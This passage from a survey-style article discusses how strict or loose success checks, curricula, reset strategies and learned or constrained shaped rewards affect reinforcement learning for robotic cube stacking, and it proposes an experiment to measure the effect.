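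Other work tightens the limit only once the policy can succeed under the current one. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, describes how DexPBT lowered its tolerance from 0.075 to 0.01 (presumably in metres). It multiplied the tolerance by 0.9 at intervals of at least 3,000 steps, once the robot had recorded three successes. If the tolerance were a circle around a stacking target, each cut would keep 81% of the accepted area, and about 20 cuts would leave less than 2% of the original. Making the whole reduction at once would probably stop the policy from learning, but a policy that has adapted to one limit will usually still meet the next.

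The limit can also loosen again during training. *Closed-Loop Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Deformable Microfiber Shape Control* (2026) used 13 levels, from 1.2 mm down to 0.01 mm. The program tightened the limit when the policy succeeded in more than 70% of the last 50 episodes and loosened it when that rate fell below 30%.

The best controlled comparison is *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which also used a reaching task. It compared policies trained only at the strictest accuracy requirement, 0.02, with policies trained at requirements drawn at random from a set of looser and stricter ones. When tested at 0.02, the policies trained on mixed requirements had learned accurate behaviour more efficiently, even though they had practised less at that accuracy. Choosing the requirements on which the policy was improving fastest worked better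 still.

Introducing a stillness requirement too early can also keep a policy from learning the task. The survey describes how RotateIt, a method for turning objects in a robot hand, penalises unwanted rotation. With the full penalty from the start, the policy learned only to hold the object still, so the designers started with no penalty and increased it gradually. A stacking reward that penalised all movement of the cube could fail the same way, because the robot could avoid the penalty by never picking up the cube. StackCube avoids this by checking stillness only as part of a finished stack.

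None of these projects stacked blocks, so their results apply to stacking only by analogy. A stacking version would be easy to write. The horizontal limit could start at a full cube width and shrink to less than half of that, while the hand's required distance grew from zero to 10 cm.

### Starting episodes near the goal

Popov and colleagues needed an existing controller to supply useful starting states. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, generate them automatically. Their system, OmniReset, uses the simulator's ability to place everything wherever the designer likes. Each episode starts in one of four kinds of state:

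- the object is on the table and the gripper is somewhere in the workspace
- the gripper is close to the object or touching it
- the gripper is holding the object in the air
- the object is at or near its goal, with the gripper near it.

To make the last kind of starting state, the program puts the object at the goal and dislodges it with small random forces. Policies learned to succeed first from states near the goal and then from states further and further away, though nobody set that order. This training needed many parallel scenes. With fewer, the policies improved when they started near the goal but struggled with the full task.

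One of Yin and colleagues' tasks is to stack one cube on another in a chosen orientation. They show its success rate only as a curve, and describe the rates across their tasks as consistently high. On three assembly tasks, the simulated policies succeeded in between 89.6% and 95.0% of attempts. The rival methods did much worse than OmniReset, even though they learned from 100 successful demonstrations and OmniReset did not.

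The success reward tests only position and orientation, so a cube that the gripper is still holding in place would pass. The rest of the reward slightly favours this, because it includes up to 0.1 per step for keeping the gripper near the object, which the robot would lose by backing away from a finished stack. This follows from the formula, but the paper doesn't describe a robot that kept holding the cube.

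Adding a release condition would probably not make learning much harder here. Some episodes could begin with the cube in place and the gripper open beside it, so the policy would only have to move the gripper away to get the reward. It could learn that step first, then work backwards to the earlier ones.

### Dense rewards learned from the checks

Writing a good shaped reward by hand takes time and, as the flipped Lego brick showed, invites mistakes. Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, have the program learn one instead. The designer writes a yes-or-no check for each stage of the task. For each stage *k*, the program trains a classifier to separate attempts that got past the stage from attempts that didn't. The reward is then

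*R* = *k* + ⅓ tanh(*D*<sub>*k*</sub>)

where *D*<sub>*k*</sub> is the classifier's output for the current state. Since the second term always lies between −⅓ and ⅓, any state in a later stage earns more than any state in an earlier one.

The closest task to stacking in *DrS* is picking up an object, moving it to a point in mid-air and keeping both the object and the arm still. The learned reward trained policies about as well as the benchmark's hand-written one, on objects that were not used to train the reward. A simpler reward that only counted completed stages had limited success in the same training time.

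Mu and colleagues loosened the check for the middle stage, counting the object as "placed" within 5 or 10 cm of the goal instead of 2.5 cm, but didn't change the final success check. Training was about as efficient as before, which suggests that intermediate checks can be quite loose if the final check is strict.

Mu and colleagues also merged stages. Learning was slower with two stages instead of three, and it failed with only one. Of the two-stage versions, the one that kept "make everything stationary" as a separate stage did slightly better. They suggest that a robot finds it hard to learn to stop without a stage for it. This result is the closest to a measurement of how much a stillness condition hinders learning, and it indicates that the effect is tolerable when the condition has its own reward.

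A reward learned this way would inherit any mistake in the stage checks. If the last check accepted a cube propped up by a finger, the classifier would learn to treat those attempts as successes.

### Keeping the shaped terms in their place

Shaped terms help a policy reach a strict check, but they can also compete with it, as when an arm hovers over the lower cube forever. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, address this with a method called HEPO. It trains two policies side by side. One learns from the shaped reward alone. The other learns from

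(1 + α) × task reward + shaped reward

and must do at least as well on the task reward as the first. Whenever it falls behind, the program raises α, so the task reward counts for more. When it is ahead, α falls again.

HEPO was tested on 29 simulated tasks, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the shaped reward alone gets 1. Scores were averaged over the middle half of the runs to limit the effect of outliers. HEPO scored 1.13, the task reward alone 0.17, and a fixed mixture of the task and shaped rewards 0.84. Potential-based shaping scored only 0.02, which is hard to reconcile with the results of *STARE-VLA*. A likely reason for the difference is that *STARE-VLA* used progress scores designed for the purpose and started from a model that could already stack occasionally.

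The paper gives results for FrankaCubeStack, one of the 29 tasks, only as learning curves. Rofunc's version of the code ends the episode at the first success, but the printed code runs it to the time limit, so the robot receives reward at every step while the cube stays stacked and stops receiving it if the cube slides off.

HEPO also worked better than ordinary training when the rewards were badly written. Twelve graduate students each wrote a shaped reward for opening a cabinet. HEPO scored 0.94 with these rewards, and ordinary training scored 0.44. Two of the students had accidentally rewarded the robot for moving away from the cabinet, and neither method learned anything from those two rewards.

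None of this makes the success check itself more accurate. HEPO will push the policy towards whatever the check accepts, including bad placements.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

The direct way to measure how a stricter criterion affects learning is to change one condition of a stacking check, retrain with everything else the same, and compare the results. No published experiment appears to do this for tolerance, release or stillness.

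The closest work on stacking is by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*. They trained simulated arms to stack slender blocks by imitating demonstrations, and varied half the width of the blocks from 10 mm down to 4 mm. By the tipping rule, that is the largest offset at which a block stays up, so gravity enforces the tolerance. They fitted the number of demonstrations *N* needed for a given success rate with

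log *N* = *m*/(*P* − *c*) + *n*

where *P* is the half-width and *c* is the finest precision the system can reach, 2.75 mm for stacking. Their published fits agree with one another if the logarithm is to base 2. On that reading, 50% success takes about 650 demonstrations at 10 mm, 2,600 at 7 mm and 54,000 at 5 mm. The last figure is an extrapolation, since the dataset sizes they list stop at 2,000.

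This suggests that tightening a tolerance makes learning only a little harder until the tolerance nears the limit of what the robot's cameras and controls allow, and then much harder. But the experiment involved no reinforcement learning, and narrower blocks are also harder to grasp, so the results don't isolate the effect of changing the check alone.

The missing experiment could use StackCube. A designer would start with the current check and change one thing at a time:

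| Condition | Current check | Stricter versions to try |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal offset | Up to 3.3 cm in any direction | Within the top face; at least 5 mm inside its edges |
| Release | No grasp detected | Hand at least 10 cm away |
| Stillness | Slow at one instant | Slow for half a second |

That makes five checks, including the original. Training on each check ten times with a sparse reward and ten times with a shaped reward would take 100 runs. The sparse runs should start some episodes close to a finished stack, because otherwise they might all fail and give no useful results. The shaped runs should keep the same rewards for reaching, grasping and lifting throughout.

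The main result would be the number of training steps each policy needs to pass its own check in, say, 80% of attempts. The designer should then score every policy with the strictest check, and rerun the simulation without the robot to see which cubes were leaning on a finger. If the argument that some checks can be made stricter without slowing learning is right, the top-face limit should add almost no training steps. The 10 cm retreat should add many steps under a sparse reward but few under a staged one.

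### Loose training with strict evaluation

If strict criteria make learning harder, a designer might train with a loose reward and apply the strict check only when measuring the result. The designer might reason that the loose reward is harmless because a policy that learned something wrong will score low on the strict check.

Some evidence supports this. Loosening an intermediate check did no visible harm in *DrS*, and practising with loose accuracy requirements helped in the reaching experiments. Strict evaluation also prevents a designer from reporting bad stacks as successes.

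Strict evaluation exposed the falling pegs in the task that Atasever and colleagues studied, and it would have shown that the robot trained by Li and colleagues never let go of its blocks. But in both cases, the designers would still have had to change the reward and train again to fix the policy.

Policies don't automatically become more precise than their training required. *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) trained a controller to insert parts into holes, with clearances that included 1.0 mm. In simulation, it succeeded in 93.1% of attempts at 0.1 mm and 74.8% at 0.02 mm, both tighter than any clearance used in training. Removing any one of the controller's basic movements barely changed the success rate at 1.0 mm but lowered it at the tighter clearances, so testing only at 1.0 mm would not have revealed the difference.

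A loose criterion is probably safe when meeting it earns only part of the reward, but risky when it earns the full reward. In the successful *DrS* cases, a loosely placed object earned some reward, but only a state that passed the strict final check earned the maximum. In the other two tasks, a peg about to fall or a tower still in the robot's grip already earned the full reward, so going further could not increase it.

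Some designers train with a stricter condition than they use for evaluation. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, trained a robot hand to move objects into chosen poses. In evaluation, an object had to come within 2 cm and 0.4 radians (23 degrees) of its goal. In training, it also had to have the right rotation speed and stay at the goal for a while, so that the policy would learn to settle the object there instead of passing through. To keep the task learnable, they tightened the tolerances and lengthened the required stay as training progressed.

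The real hand reached 95.2% of its goals. Many other features of the training contributed to that, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the stricter condition, but it does show that a policy trained under a strict condition can have a high success rate. A stacking policy could also be required in training to move the hand away and leave the cube standing for half a second, even if its benchmark only checks for a grasp at one instant.
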